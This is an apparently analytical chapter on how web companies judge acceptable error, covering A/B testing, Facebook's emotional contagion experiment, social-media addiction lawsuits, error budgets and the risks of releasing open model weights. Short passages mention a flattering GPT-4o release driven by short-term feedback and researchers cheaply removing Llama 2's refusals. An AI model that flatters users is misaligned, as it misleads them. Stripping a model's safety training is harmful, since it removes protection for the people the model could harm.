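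US housing officials charged Facebook with discrimination in 2019, partly over how its system chose who saw housing adverts. The company said it was surprised, because it had been working with the officials and had already taken significant steps against discriminatory adverts. In 2022 it settled a case with the Justice Department, paid a penalty of about $115,000 and agreed to change how it delivers housing adverts. Its new system compares the people who could have seen an advert with those who did. The agreed target was that, by the end of 2023, the gap between the two groups would be no more than 10% in 91.7% of the adverts covered when measured by sex, and in 81% when measured by estimated race. This target is also a tolerance for error, but it applies to groups of people, and the company had to start measuring something it had ignored when predicting clicks.

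### Facebook's ranking in Myanmar

In August 2017 Myanmar's army began a campaign of killing and burning against the Rohingya, a mostly Muslim minority, and more than 700,000 people fled to Bangladesh. Posts calling for violence against the Rohingya had circulated for years on Facebook, which was the main way many people in the country used the internet. United Nations investigators reported in 2018 that Facebook had been useful to people who wanted to spread hatred, and that the company's response had been slow and ineffective. Reuters found that in early 2015 only two of the people reviewing reported posts for Facebook spoke Burmese.

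People disagree about how much of this to blame on ranking. The persecution began decades before Facebook, and army officers secretly ran some of the pages that spread hatred. Those pages could have found readers on any popular service. Amnesty International argued in 2022 that Facebook's ranking pushed hateful posts to more people because it favoured whatever provoked a reaction. That is plausible, and leaked company documents about other countries support it. But nobody has been able to compare Myanmar with an otherwise identical country where Facebook showed posts in chronological order.

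In November 2018, after commissioning an outside review, Facebook said it had not done enough to stop people from using the service to incite violence, but it did not accept that its ranking had caused the killings. By then it had hired about a hundred Burmese speakers as reviewers and removed the accounts of senior officers.

Whatever ranking contributed, the case shows that a disaster in one country can barely change a worldwide average. About 20 million of Facebook's more than two billion users, or 1%, were in Myanmar. If the rate of dangerous posts there had started at the world average and tripled while the rate elsewhere stayed constant, the worldwide rate would have risen by only 2%. Engineers could have found the change by looking at the country separately, as McMahan and colleagues did for adverts, but only if somebody was measuring incitement in Burmese.

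Varshney gives choosing the top story as one example of a Type B application. That category probably fits a portal that picks from professional news articles, but a feed that picks from anything the public writes, in a country close to mass violence, makes a seemingly similar choice under very different conditions.

### The addictive-design cases

Lawsuits in the United States have since tested whether a feed can harm someone simply through how much they use it. A 20-year-old woman in Los Angeles won the first of these cases to reach a jury. In March 2026, the jury found that Meta and Google had designed their platforms negligently and had failed to warn users of the dangers, according to Claims Journal's *Meta Asks California Judge to Throw out Landmark Social Media Addiction Verdict* (2026). The jury set damages at $4.2 million against Meta and $1.8 million against Google.

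Meta replied that teenage mental health is "profoundly complex and cannot be linked to a single app", and Google replied that YouTube is a streaming platform, not a social media site, according to Michigan Public's *Jury finds Meta and Google negligent in social media harms trial* (2026). In June the trial judge refused to overturn the verdict and held that Section 230, the law that protects websites from liability for what their users post, did not bar the claims, as Mealey's reported in *Challenges To $6M Verdict Rejected In 'Addiction' Trial Against Meta, YouTube* (2026). Both companies have appealed.

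New Mexico won a separate case against Meta. A jury penalized the company $375 million in March, and in August the judge ordered it to pay another $567 million and to limit users under 18 to 90 hours a month, according to ABC News' *A look at major lawsuits against Meta and other social media companies* (2026). The state had also accused Meta of concealing what it knew about child sexual exploitation, so the penalty is not a verdict on feed ranking alone. Meta disagrees with the verdict. According to ABC News' *New Mexico judge orders new child safeguards for Meta* (2026), the judge compared the company's platforms to factories, which is apt in one respect, since a factory can make sound products and still pollute a river.

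The largest case ended on 26 August, when Meta agreed to settle with the four states trying their claims in Oakland, California, and with dozens of others. Meta will pay at least $12.1 billion over ten years, and up to $17.1 billion if rival companies adopt similar protections, according to the Washington Examiner's *Meta agrees to pay up to $17.1 billion* (2026). A federal judge approved the deal the same day, as Law360 reported in *Meta Judge Quickly OKs $17B Deal Over Social Media Harms*.

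Before the settlement, Arturo Béjar, a former engineering director at Meta, testified that the company judged its products by how often and how long people used them, even at the expense of their wellbeing. Ortutay and Chan (2026) report this testimony in *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial*, along with Meta's position that the deal builds on its long-standing efforts to support teenagers and parents. At the start of the trial, Meta told the jury that the case concerned only narrow questions of privacy and consumer protection, according to Daily Journal's *Meta, states clash over what is on trial in youth addiction case*.

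The settlement terms indicate much about what the states thought was wrong. The California Attorney General's Office lists them in *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026). Users under 18 get a default limit of two hours a day and a block from midnight to 6 a.m., which only a parent can lift. Notifications stop at night and during school, "like" counts disappear, and teenagers can choose a feed that is not personalised. Hardly any of this would make recommendations more accurate. The limits apply to total use because a feed can harm a child even when it correctly predicts what the child will watch next, hundreds of times in a night.

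Varshney's definition can cover this kind of harm, since it assigns a severity to sets of events as well as to single ones. But when he sorted applications into types, he weighed outcomes one prediction at a time. If the unit were a year of one teenager's use, some feeds might move from Type B to Type A.

The courts have not decided whether the feeds caused the harm. More than 3,000 cases are pending in the California proceeding and over 3,000 more in a federal one, and judges chose a few representative cases to try first. Most of those have ended early. Bansal's *Social Media Addiction Cases Are Settling Before Trial. What Does It Mean?* (2026) reports that in July one plaintiff settled with TikTok, YouTube and Snap and dropped her claim against Meta, and that by 2 November all four companies had settled with two teenagers whose joint trial was about to open.

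A settlement is not an admission of liability, and one contested jury verdict is weak evidence about thousands of other users. Gregory Dickinson, a law professor, told Bansal that the companies have decent defences, especially on causation, because a plaintiff would struggle to show that one particular feature caused her harm. Another law professor, Eric Goldman, compared the test cases to a statistical sample and said that when litigants drop out, nobody gets the data.

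A single ranking error therefore did little harm, but that doesn't show that the system as a whole was safe. Even the financial cost to Meta has been modest so far, with the guaranteed part of its settlement coming to about $1.2 billion a year, or 0.6% of its 2025 revenue. The states sued in 2023 and settled in 2026, long after Meta made the disputed design choices. Engineers who judged acceptable error by the logs would have seen daily evidence that individual mistakes did little harm, but almost no evidence of the harms that took years to appear.

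## Experiments on users

A click log records how people respond to the existing product. To learn how they would respond to a change, web companies run A/B tests, which give randomly chosen users different versions of the product and compare what they do. Ranking companies decide many of their changes this way, so engineers may well have learned from these tests how much evidence a release needs.

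### One test from start to finish

A search company might want to know whether longer advert titles attract more clicks. Its software combines each user's ID with the test's name, scrambles the result into a number, and uses that number to decide which titles the user sees, so that half see the old titles and half see the new ones. Someone who returns the next day stays in the same group. Since users' characteristics don't affect the assignment, the groups should be alike in age, income and everything else, apart from small chance differences.

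The team chooses its main measure in advance, in this case the click rate. *Online randomized controlled experiments at scale* (Kohavi, Tang and colleagues, 2020) recommends a main measure that reflects the organisation's long-term aims but can also change within a short test, such as the number of visits each user makes. The team also picks guardrail metrics, commonly page loading time and crashes, which must not worsen whatever happens to the main measure.

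Then the team needs a decision rule, such as releasing the new titles if the click rate rises by more than chance would explain and no guardrail metric worsens. Suppose each version gets 8 million displays, and the old titles get 160,000 clicks (2.00%) and the new ones 161,600 (2.02%). The gap of 0.02 percentage points is nearly three times its standard error of 0.007. If the titles made no difference, chance would produce a gap that large in fewer than 1 in 200 tests. The company releases the new titles.

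Experiments on users are largely automated. At the companies that Kohavi and colleagues describe, a test starts with a small percentage of users in one data centre. The system recalculates the results about every 15 minutes and stops the test if certain measures worsen too much. If nothing goes wrong for several hours, it includes more users. The final result is usually based on one or two weeks of data.

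The system also checks the sizes of the groups. In one example, a test that should have split its users equally had 821,588 in one group and 815,482 in the other. A fair split would produce a gap this large only about twice in a million tests, so the system rejects the result. Less careful companies can miss such faults for months. Matias, Munger and colleagues (2024), in *Author Correction*, warned that a technical fault at the media site Upworthy may have spoiled the random assignment in 7,004 of its headline tests, or 22% of the archive they had published.

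### From a few tests to thousands

Web companies made it very easy to run experiments with random assignment, an older method that shares its statistical roots with medical trials. Google ran its first A/B test in 2000, on how many results to show per page. By the writer Jim Manzi's count, quoted in Kohavi (2012), Google ran roughly 12,000 randomised experiments in 2009. At Google, Bing and LinkedIn, the number of tests grew about tenfold in the four years after each company passed one new test a day.

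Google, LinkedIn and Microsoft could expand their testing this fast because they stopped limiting each user to one test. By 2020, a visitor to any of the three was in tens of experiments at once. Kohavi and colleagues report over 20,000 tests a year, but don't make clear whether that is the total or the figure for each company. The count also depends on how a test is defined, since one that expands from 1% of users to 5% and then 10% can count as one or three. Kohavi and colleagues also name Facebook among the companies that run hundreds of tests at a time, each on millions of users.

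Advertising gave these companies a strong reason to test small changes. A search engine that earns billions from one page loses tens of millions of dollars if it overlooks a 0.5% fall in revenue. Managers at Bing had given low priority to a change to advert titles that took days to program, but it was worth over $100 million a year. Adjustments to Google's colours were worth over $200 million.

The tests also showed how badly experts judge their own ideas. About two thirds of the ideas that teams at Google, LinkedIn and Microsoft built and tested failed to improve the intended measure, and in search the failure rate was 80% to 90%. About 10% of Google's tests in 2009 led to a change in the business. Dmitriev (2016), in a talk on Microsoft's experiments, said that a third of the company's ideas helped, a third made no detectable difference, and a third did harm. These figures come from people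 who run testing systems and have an interest in showing that testing is necessary. But the figures are similar across companies, and they reflect badly on the colleagues who had the ideas.

If most ideas fail, many apparent successes will be false. Suppose a search team tests 1,000 ideas, of which 100 work and 900 do nothing. A typical test detects four fifths of the ideas that work, which gives 80 real successes. Chance makes about 2.5% of the useless ideas look like improvements, which adds 22 or 23 false successes, more than a fifth of all apparent successes. Teams working on search relevance therefore repeat a successful test and get credit only for the second result.

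This changed what engineers regarded as an achievement. Kohavi and colleagues describe teams that used to aim to finish a feature by a certain date and now aim to improve the main measure by some percentage over a year. Releases that once came every six months now come several times a day. Engineers trained this way naturally distrust any opinion about a product that real users haven't tried, which is reasonable when a bad idea costs a little revenue for a few hours.

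### What a test can detect

A team can estimate in advance how many people a test needs:

number in each group ≈ 16 × variance / effect²

The effect is the smallest difference the team wants to detect. The variance is how much the measure varies between cases, and for a yes-or-no outcome with probability p it is p × (1 − p). The 16 comes from the conventions of allowing a 5% chance of a false alarm when there is no effect and requiring an 80% chance of detecting a real one. To meet both, the effect must be about 2.8 standard errors. The squared standard error of the difference between two groups of size n is 2 × variance / n, so n must be 2 × 2.8², or about 16, times the variance divided by the squared effect.

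For a 2% click rate, the variance is 0.02 × 0.98 = 0.0196. A 1% relative change in that rate is 0.0002, and detecting it takes about 7.8 million displays in each group. The number needed is somewhat higher, because repeated displays to the same person are not independent. At the 100,000 requests a second that Google's advert model handled, with one advert per request, both groups would reach that size in under three minutes. Companies run tests for longer partly because people behave differently at weekends.

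Suppose a new version doubles the rate of a serious harm, from 1 in 100,000 people to 2 in 100,000. The variance and the effect are both about 0.00001, so the rule gives 1.6 million people in each group. With groups of that size, the company should expect about 16 cases among users of the old version and 32 among users of the new one. Allowing for the greater variance at the higher rate raises the requirement to about 2.4 million per group. A very large company could manage that, since tests at Bing, Google and LinkedIn commonly include over a million users. But the test will show the difference only if the company records the harm and it appears before the test ends.

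Harm to users can even look like success when nobody measures it. In 2012 Bing's engineers described a test in which a bug gave people very poor search results. Searches per user rose by over 10% and advertising revenue per user by over 30%, because people had to search again and the adverts looked better by comparison. A team judging the test by either number would have released the bug to everyone. This is one reason experimenters came to prefer visits per user, which tend to fall when a search engine gets worse.

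A company that expects delayed effects can watch for them by keeping a small group on the old version for months after everyone else has changed. In 2015, Henning Hohnhold, Deirdre O'Brien and Diane Tang of Google described how they used long experiments to measure whether people who saw poor adverts learned to ignore adverts in general. The work led Google to halve the amount of advertising on mobile search. An advertising company can therefore take long-term effects on users into account, at least when those effects threaten its revenue.

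Effects on other people are harder to measure because the comparison assumes that what happens to one group does not affect the other, which is often false on a social network. If a new feature makes harassment easier, the harassers will be in the group that has the feature, but their targets may be spread evenly across both. Both groups then suffer equally, so the comparison doesn't show the harm. It also misses harm to people who don't use the product, because they are in neither group.

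### Facebook's emotional contagion experiment

For one week in January 2012, Facebook changed the mix of emotions in some people's news feeds without telling them. Adam Kramer of Facebook ran the experiment, which he had designed with two Cornell University researchers. The experiment, published as *Experimental evidence of massive-scale emotional contagion through social networks* (Kramer, Guillory and Hancock, 2014), tested whether emotions spread between friends who only read each other's posts.

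The experiment covered 689,003 people who used Facebook in English. Software counted a post as positive if it contained a word from a standard list of positive words, and used a second list for negative posts. Each time people in one group loaded their feeds, the software omitted some of their friends' positive posts. Each of these posts had a 10% to 90% chance of being omitted, depending on the user's ID. For a second group, the software omitted negative posts in the same way. The omitted posts stayed on the friends' own pages and could appear the next time the feed loaded.

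Each experimental group had its own control group, whose feeds lost a similar share of posts at random. The controls had to differ because 46.8% of posts contained positive words and 22.4% contained negative ones. Hiding a tenth of the positive posts removes 4.68% of the feed, while hiding a tenth of the negative posts removes 2.24%.

About 155,000 people in each of the four groups posted at least once that week. The outcomes were the percentages of positive words and negative words in their posts.

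| Posts withheld | Change in positive words (percentage points) | Change in negative words (percentage points) | Words written, compared with control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | −0.10 | +0.04 | 96.7% |
| Negative | +0.06 | −0.07 | 99.7% |

The largest change was about one word in a thousand, or 0.02 standard deviations. By the sample-size rule, detecting an effect that small takes 16 / 0.02², or 40,000, people in each group, and Facebook had far more than that. Kramer and his co-authors concluded that friends' emotions influence our moods. But a word count is weak evidence of mood, because people whose friends share less good news may share less of their own without feeling any worse.

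The experiment also could not show whether it hurt a few vulnerable people. If 1 person in 100,000 normally has a personal crisis in a given week, each group would have had one or two. Facebook recorded the words in people's posts but did not measure crises.

The paper's publication in June 2014 drew a public outcry over consent. The paper stated that users gave informed consent by agreeing to Facebook's Data Use Policy when they opened an account. Journalists soon found that the policy in force in January 2012 did not mention research, and that Facebook had added the word four months later. The journal's editor-in-chief, Verma, wrote in *Editorial Expression of Concern and Correction* that the data collection "may have involved practices that were not fully consistent with the principles" of informed consent and the chance to opt out. The journal did not retract the paper.

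The main US standard for research on people is the Common Rule, which usually requires an ethics board to review a study and the participants to agree to it. It binds federal agencies, the researchers they fund, and institutions that have promised to follow it. Facebook is a private company and paid for its own experiment, so it did not have to comply, as Verma noted. Cornell's board decided the project fell outside its programme because Facebook had conducted it for internal purposes. The rule also did not prohibit the Cornell researchers from using data Facebook had already collected.

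The legal requirements therefore depended first on who ran and funded the experiment, and only then on its risk. Even if the Common Rule had applied, a review board might have waived consent, as it can when the risk is minimal and the research would otherwise be impracticable. Law professors James Grimmelmann and Leslie Meltzer Henry argued that Facebook had broken a Maryland law that extends the federal standards to privately funded research. In October 2014 Facebook announced stricter internal review of its research.

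### The defence of testing, and the replies

Facebook has to rank the feed somehow, and before the experiment its software already determined how many cheerful posts each person saw. Nobody knew what effect this had, and few people complained. The bioethicist Michelle Meyer uses such cases to defend company experiments. Suppose a company could acceptably give everyone version A or give everyone version B, and nobody knows which is better. If it gives each version to half its users, everyone receives something the company could acceptably have given them anyway, and the company learns which version to keep. Without the test, it might give everyone the worse version indefinitely.

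The education company Pearson, for example, gave encouraging messages to some students using its software and not to others, and critics condemned it for experimenting. The students who didn't get the messages attempted more problems. If Pearson had followed its instincts, it would probably have given the messages to everyone, and hardly anyone would have objected. NYU Langone Health, a hospital system in New York, completed ten randomised tests of its routine practices in a year and similarly found that its appointment-reminder letters did nothing, according to Kohavi and colleagues.

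In *Objecting to experiments that compare two unobjectionable policies or treatments*, Meyer, Heck and colleagues (2019) tested whether people judge experiments more harshly than the policies they compare. Across 16 studies, 5,873 participants each read about one decision and rated it from 1 (very inappropriate) to 5 (very appropriate). In the first study, a hospital director wanted doctors to follow safety precautions when inserting catheters. Some participants read that the director had the precautions printed on every doctor's badge, some that he put up posters, and some that he assigned patients at random to one or the other. The average ratings were 3.93 for badges, 4.35 for posters and 2.74 for the experiment.

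Other studies used different subjects. The table gives the percentage of participants who called each decision inappropriate in four of them.

| Subject | Policy A for everyone | Policy B for everyone | Experiment comparing A and B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design of driverless cars | 11.5% | 19.0% | 28.0% |
| Employee retirement plans | 19.4% | 19.4% | 36.8% |
| Poverty relief | 24.0% | 10.7% | 35.0% |
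| Basic income | 20.6% | 18.9% | 21.9% |

Participants' explanations suggest that they judged experiments and policies by different standards. In the four studies where the researchers classified the comments, 18% of those who read about an experiment complained that nobody had asked for consent or given notice. Fewer than 1% of those who read about a policy applied to everyone made that complaint, although nobody had asked for consent in that case either. Healthcare workers and people with science degrees were just as averse to experiments.

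Dietvorst, Mislavsky and Simonsohn (2019), in *Experimentation Aversion*, replied that such results can appear even if nobody dislikes experiments. Suppose a restaurant gives diners either a dairy or a peanut dessert at random. If 30% of people can't eat dairy and a different 30% can't eat peanuts, each dessert is unacceptable to 30%, but the experiment is unacceptable to 60%. The figures in the table fit this explanation. For retirement plans, the objections to A and B add up to 38.8%, slightly more than the 36.8% who objected to the experiment. For poverty relief, the two totals are almost equal.

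On this view, a fair test compares each person's rating of the experiment with the same person's rating of the policy they like less. Meyer and her colleagues could not make this comparison because each participant rated only one decision. Dietvorst and his co-authors estimated the missing pairs of ratings for seven of the nine topics, using new data on how closely people's ratings of policies A and B agree. The experiments averaged 3.48 and the policies people liked less averaged 3.44, so the aversion disappeared. The same three researchers had found in *Critical Condition* that people accept a company's experiment whenever they accept every policy in it, even if the experiment involves deception.

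Heck, Chabris and colleagues (2020) then collected the missing pairs of ratings in *Objecting to experiments even while approving of the policies or treatments*, asking 1,955 people to rate both policies and the experiment. In four of five scenarios, all but the one about driverless cars, the experiment scored below even the policy each person liked less. Overall, 24% of participants objected to the experiment but to neither policy, which the dessert example can't explain. Opinion was divided, though, with 44% ranking the experiment worst and 37% ranking it best.

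Later work suggests that the aversion is real but sensitive to how researchers ask about it. Mažar (2023), in *Experiment aversion does not appear to generalize*, reported a repeat of one of the original studies and six variations on it. Bas, Vosgerau and Ciulli (2023), in *No evidence that experiment aversion is not a robust empirical phenomenon*, pointed out that the exact repeat had reproduced the aversion perfectly. They argued that the variations had changed too many details at once to show which ones made it disappear.

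People also seem more willing to experiment when they have to make the decision. *Revealed preferences for policy experiments* (Chlond, Goeschl and Lohse, 2025) studied a German programme that helps poor households replace old refrigerators. When asked which way of promoting it was morally most appropriate, 39% of participants chose an experiment over using one method for everyone. When other participants made a choice that could decide what happened to 200 real households, 72% chose the experiment. So did 67% of a small group of welfare officials and charity staff. Participants in the real decision could later earn money by predicting the results, which may have made information more attractive to them than to an ordinary voter.

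Meyer's defence doesn't depend on how this dispute ends. It is sound whenever both versions are acceptable, and the Microsoft figures strengthen it, since a third of the company's ideas would have done harm if released to everyone. It is less clear whether the defence covers the Facebook experiment. Dietvorst and his co-authors argue that the famous scandals involved policies that people would have rejected even without an experiment. The dating site OkCupid, for example, told some badly matched users that they were good matches. Many people would also object if Facebook hid friends' happy posts from all its users without giving a reason. But a ranking formula could produce the same feed by accident, and users would never know.

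The defence also depends on the test showing which version is better for users. A test that counts only clicks can't show that, so a company that runs one has a weaker claim to be acting in its users' interests.

### OpenAI and MIT's trial with volunteers

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports an OpenAI and MIT Media Lab experiment that resembled a medical trial more than a web test. The researchers recruited 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned each person to one of nine combinations of mode (text, a neutral voice or a more engaging voice) and conversation type (personal, non-personal or open-ended). An ethics board approved the study, and the researchers registered their plan in advance, according to OpenAI.

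The main measures were participants' own reports of loneliness, time spent with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use of it. The trial found no significant effects from the assigned conditions. Participants who chose to use the chatbot more had worse outcomes, but the researchers didn't assign the amount of use, so this doesn't show that heavier use caused them. Lonely people may talk to chatbots more. Everyone in the trial used ChatGPT, so it could not compare using a chatbot with not using one.

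The trial was small by the standards of web companies. Each of the three modes had about 327 people. By the sample-size rule, the smallest difference the trial could detect between two modes was around 0.22 standard deviations, eleven times the largest effect in the Facebook experiment. Measuring people before and after makes a trial somewhat more sensitive than the rule implies, but a harm that affects 1 user in 100,000 would almost certainly not appear among 981 people.

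Frontier laboratories still use web companies' methods. Within weeks of publishing this trial, OpenAI released a flattering version of its GPT-4o model that had done well in an A/B test. In a statement that a user reposted as *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company admitted to relying too much on short-term feedback. It bought the A/B testing company Statsig later that year.

### Four questions about testing on users

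People who object to "testing on users" may be objecting to any of four things, and an experiment can be acceptable in one respect but not another.

| | Random assignment | Consent | What the company measures | Who bears the risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary A/B test | Yes | Terms of service | Clicks, visits, revenue | Some users, and people they affect |
| Facebook, 2012 | Yes | Terms of service | Emotional words in posts | Some users, and people they affect |
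| OpenAI and MIT, 2025 | Yes | Volunteers agreed to take part | Loneliness, dependence, social contact | Mainly the volunteers |
| Untested release | No | Terms of service | Whatever the logs contain | All users, and people they affect |

Random assignment is the easiest practice to defend, because companies would otherwise usually release the same change to everyone, with less chance of noticing a fault. Consent is a harder problem, because someone in dozens of tests at once can't sensibly consider each one, and asking permission to try a new font would only teach people to click "agree". A company could still ask separately before an experiment on mood or health, where many people would want a say.

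If a frontier laboratory judged its products by a week or two of clicks and visits, that would be stronger evidence of advertising's influence than its use of random assignment. Medical researchers also assign people at random, but relying on such short-term measures is much more specific to web companies.

Frontier models differ from adverts most in their risks. In an ordinary A/B test, the company gains if the new version succeeds and its users bear most of the harm if it fails, but both the gain and the harm are usually small. If a new version of a model is slightly more willing to help someone make a poison, the likely victims are in neither test group and have not agreed to any terms of service. Even if the company enlarged the test or got consent from every user, those people would still have no say in it, and its results would not include the harm to them.

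## Releasing first and repairing later

An A/B test usually ends after a week or two, and some faults take longer to appear. Web companies release the new version anyway and expect to find the remaining faults while the public uses it. At well-run companies, engineers have built tools that reduce this risk by limiting how many people encounter a fault and for how long.

### How engineers undo a release

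When engineers at a search company finish new code for pricing adverts, they install it on a few servers and leave the old code on the rest. They call the first group a canary, after the birds miners took underground to warn of gas. If the canary servers fail no more often than the others, the engineers release the new code in stages, perhaps to 1% of traffic, then 10%, then all of it.

They can also put a new feature behind a switch, often called a feature flag. The program checks a setting each time it reaches the new code, and someone can change that setting in seconds without installing anything. Facebook's version, Gatekeeper, lets engineers turn a feature on for employees only, for one country or for a chosen percentage of users.

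Monitoring is harder for machine learning than for ordinary software, because a model that makes bad predictions doesn't crash. Sculley, Holt and colleagues, in *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (2015), suggest monitoring the model's calibration, because a sudden shift in it often means that the data or the world has changed. This check isn't enough on its own, because a model that predicted the average every time would pass it. They also suggest setting limits on a system's actions, so that an alarm goes off if, for example, a spam filter suddenly marks ten times as many messages as usual.

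If something goes wrong, engineers turn the feature off or roll the service back to an earlier version. This restores the old code but doesn't reverse what the new code has already done, such as sending emails. The old code also may not be able to read records that the new code wrote.

On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike skipped these precautions and sent a faulty update for its scanning software to all its customers at once. It withdrew the update 78 minutes later, but by then about 8.5 million Windows computers had crashed. Many could not restart properly to receive the correction, so people had to repair them by hand, and airlines cancelled flights for days. Sending the update to a small group of computers first would almost certainly have exposed the fault.

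### Google's error budget

Gradual rollout limits the damage from one release, but a company also has to decide how often to take the risk. Google's *Embracing Risk*, a chapter of its handbook on running large services, describes a rule for this. A product team first sets a target for the share of requests that must succeed over a quarter. The error budget is whatever the target leaves over:

error budget = (1 − target) × number of requests

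A service with a 99.9% success target has an error budget of 1,000 failures per million requests. The team can release new versions while some of the budget remains. Once failures use it up, the team stops releasing and works on stability. Stopping releases is effective because changes cause roughly 70% of outages, according to Google's *Example Error Budget Policy*.

The rule settles an old conflict between developers and the engineers who run the service. Managers judge developers mainly by how much they release and the engineers by how rarely the service fails, so developers want to release sooner than the engineers do. With an agreed budget, developers who have used up most of it will ask for more testing themselves, since another failure would stop their own launch. The rule can be relaxed, though. Developers who have trouble launching may get the target lowered. An outage that used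 up a month's budget in a day would require a month without releases, but Google Cloud (2018) conceded that this may be unacceptable in practice and recommended drastically slowing releases instead.

Google treats the target as a maximum as well as a minimum. If a service is much more reliable than its target, Google has missed chances to add features or save money. In the chapter's example, raising the target from 99.9% to 99.99% is worth $900 for a service with $1 million in revenue, so the company should do it only if it costs less than that. Google notes that this calculation is particularly easy for its advertising teams because each failed request has a price. The error budget therefore suits advertising especially well, but this doesn't show that the idea came from there, since Google also applies it to email, maps and data storage.

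The basic calculation counts every failed request equally, which Google acknowledges is a problem. If a contacts app sometimes fails to show a profile picture, engineers can fix it while the app keeps running, but if the app shows one user's private contacts to another, they should consider shutting down the whole service.

For the chapter *Lessons Learned from Other Industries*, Google interviewed employees who had worked on submarines, nuclear plants, air traffic control and eye surgery. One had designed defence systems, where a team might spend a year on the design and three weeks writing the code. The chapter concludes that Google can use error budgets because, for most of its products, "lives are not directly at risk". Citing Google to justify error budgets in medicine or weapons research would ignore that condition.

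### "Move fast and break things"

The best-known slogan for releasing first and repairing later is Facebook's "Move fast and break things". In a letter to investors in the company's 2012 prospectus, Mark Zuckerberg explained that "if you never break anything, you're probably not moving fast enough". Google's numerical upper limit on reliability rests on the same reasoning.

In April 2014 Zuckerberg told a conference of outside developers that Facebook had changed its motto to "Move fast with stable infrastructure". He said breaking things no longer made the company faster, because engineers had to go back and fix the bugs. Facebook also promised to keep the core interfaces that other companies' apps relied on stable for two years. By 2017 it was releasing each batch of website changes first to employees, then to 2% of its servers, and then to all of its servers. In 2022 the company's list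 of values still included "Move fast" but left out "with stable infrastructure".

The revision made Facebook more reliable, but it was a response to the problems bugs caused for Facebook and its developers. An engineer could follow the new motto without ever looking at how the feed affected its readers. The slogan is also weak evidence that Facebook learned to work this way from advertising. Adverts already brought in most of the company's revenue, but Zuckerberg presented the habit as part of "the Hacker Way", a culture of programmers who build things quickly and test their limits.

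### Criticism from advertising engineers

Some of the strongest early criticism of moving fast in machine learning came from people who worked on adverts. Seven of the ten engineers who wrote *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* had also worked on Google's 2013 paper about click prediction. *Hidden Technical Debt* borrowed its central idea from the programmer Ward Cunningham, who in 1992 compared hasty code to a loan. A shortcut gets the product out sooner and may be worthwhile, but it slows every later change, and the delays compound.

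Sculley and colleagues argued that machine learning systems accumulate this debt especially fast, partly because their components are hard to separate. Suppose a click model uses another team's signal, which has always been a fifth too high. The model has learned to compensate, so when the other team corrects the signal, the model's predictions go wrong, even though each team has done its job properly. Other programs may also use the model's predictions without its owners' knowledge, so changing the model can break them. The learning code might make up 5% or less of a mature system, with the rest moving data in and out.

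The paper's most dramatic example is the trading firm Knight Capital, which lost $465 million in 45 minutes in 2012 when obsolete code started running again. Technicians had failed to install a new program on one of eight servers, and a setting meant for the new program activated an old one there. While trying to stop the losses, staff removed the new program from the other seven servers. The rollback made the losses worse because the old program then started on those servers too, which shows that returning to an earlier version is safe only if that version is safe under present conditions.

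Sculley and colleagues wanted teams to reward people for deleting features and simplifying systems as much as for improving accuracy. They said it was rarely wise to accept a massive increase in complexity for a tiny gain in accuracy, even though their own field prized gains of a fraction of a percent. The problems they described have persisted. In *Investigating Issues that Lead to Code Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (Ximenes, 2025), nine experienced practitioners reviewed a list of problems that cause such debt and rated 24 of them highly relevant.

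So engineers in advertising had reservations about haste, but the problems that worried Sculley and colleagues mostly affected the company itself: slow maintenance, wasted computing and faults in the running service. They also argued that tests before release cannot show that a system works in a changing world, and that live monitoring with automatic responses is critical. This is good advice for a click model, but it means that engineers discover many faults only after release.

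### When repair after release is safe

Releasing a product before finding all its faults is reasonable under four conditions. People notice faults quickly, engineers can repair them quickly, the harm done in the meantime has a limit, and none of it is irreversible. The first three determine how much harm accumulates:

harm before repair = uses per day × chance of harm per use × days until repair

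Suppose a chatbot has 100 million conversations a day, one in a million seriously harms someone, and the company takes three days to fix the fault. That is 100 cases of serious harm a day, or 300 by the time of the fix, and rolling back the software would not undo them. If each case were instead a $1 overcharge to an advertiser, the total would be $300, and the company could refund it.

A gradual rollout reduces harm, but it also produces fewer warnings. If only 1% of conversations used the new version, the same three days would produce three serious harms instead of 300. If one victim in ten reports the harm, there is a 74% chance that the company receives no report in those three days, and it may then release the faulty version to everyone. Whatever the size of the rollout, an average of ten people will have been harmed by the time the company receives its first report. A small rollout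 mainly limits the harm between that report and the repair.

The conditions lead to different conclusions for an advert, a medical answer and a set of model weights. Model weights are the numbers that a model learns in training, and anyone with a copy can use them to run the model.

| | Mispriced advert | Wrong medical answer | Downloadable weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do people notice quickly? | Usually, from revenue or complaints | Often not, because the harm happens elsewhere | Often not, because copies run on other people's computers |
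| Can the company repair it quickly? | Yes, usually by rollback | Only if it has a version without the fault | Only for people who choose to replace their copy |
| Is the harm limited until then? | Yes, to a sum of money | No, one answer can contribute to a death | Only by the worst use of the model |
| Can the company reverse the harm? | Yes, by refund | Not always | It cannot recall the copies |

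Someone who asks a chatbot whether two drugs are safe together may get a wrong answer that reads like a right one. If they later fall ill, they may never connect the illness to the answer, and the error may not stand out in the company's logs. Rolling back to the previous model may not help, because it may give the same answer. Correcting the answer to one wording of the question may not correct it for other wordings. The risk also depends on what the person would have done without the chatbot, since one that is occasionally wrong may still be better than a guess.

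A company can't repair or recall the copies of a model that people have downloaded. In February 2023 Meta offered the weights of its LLaMA model to approved researchers, and within about a week someone had posted them publicly online. Safety training offers limited protection once a model's weights are public. Later in 2023 Simon Lermen, Charlie Rogers-Smith and Jeffrey Ladish removed most of the refusals from Meta's Llama 2 models for less than $200 each.

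*Why They're Worried* (Struckman and Kupiec, 2023) recounts an interview in which Yu-Ting Kuo, a retired Microsoft vice-president, described a similar loss of control. Kuo's team was excited when Microsoft published an open-source facial recognition system in 2015, and did not foresee that government agencies might use it to harm citizens. He now regrets that.

Open release lets outsiders examine a model, improve it and run it on private data. If the model can do little damage, it hardly matters that nobody can recall it. But a company that releases a model openly can't count on repairing it later, so before the release it needs to do all the testing that the model's abilities call for.

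### Proving safety before use

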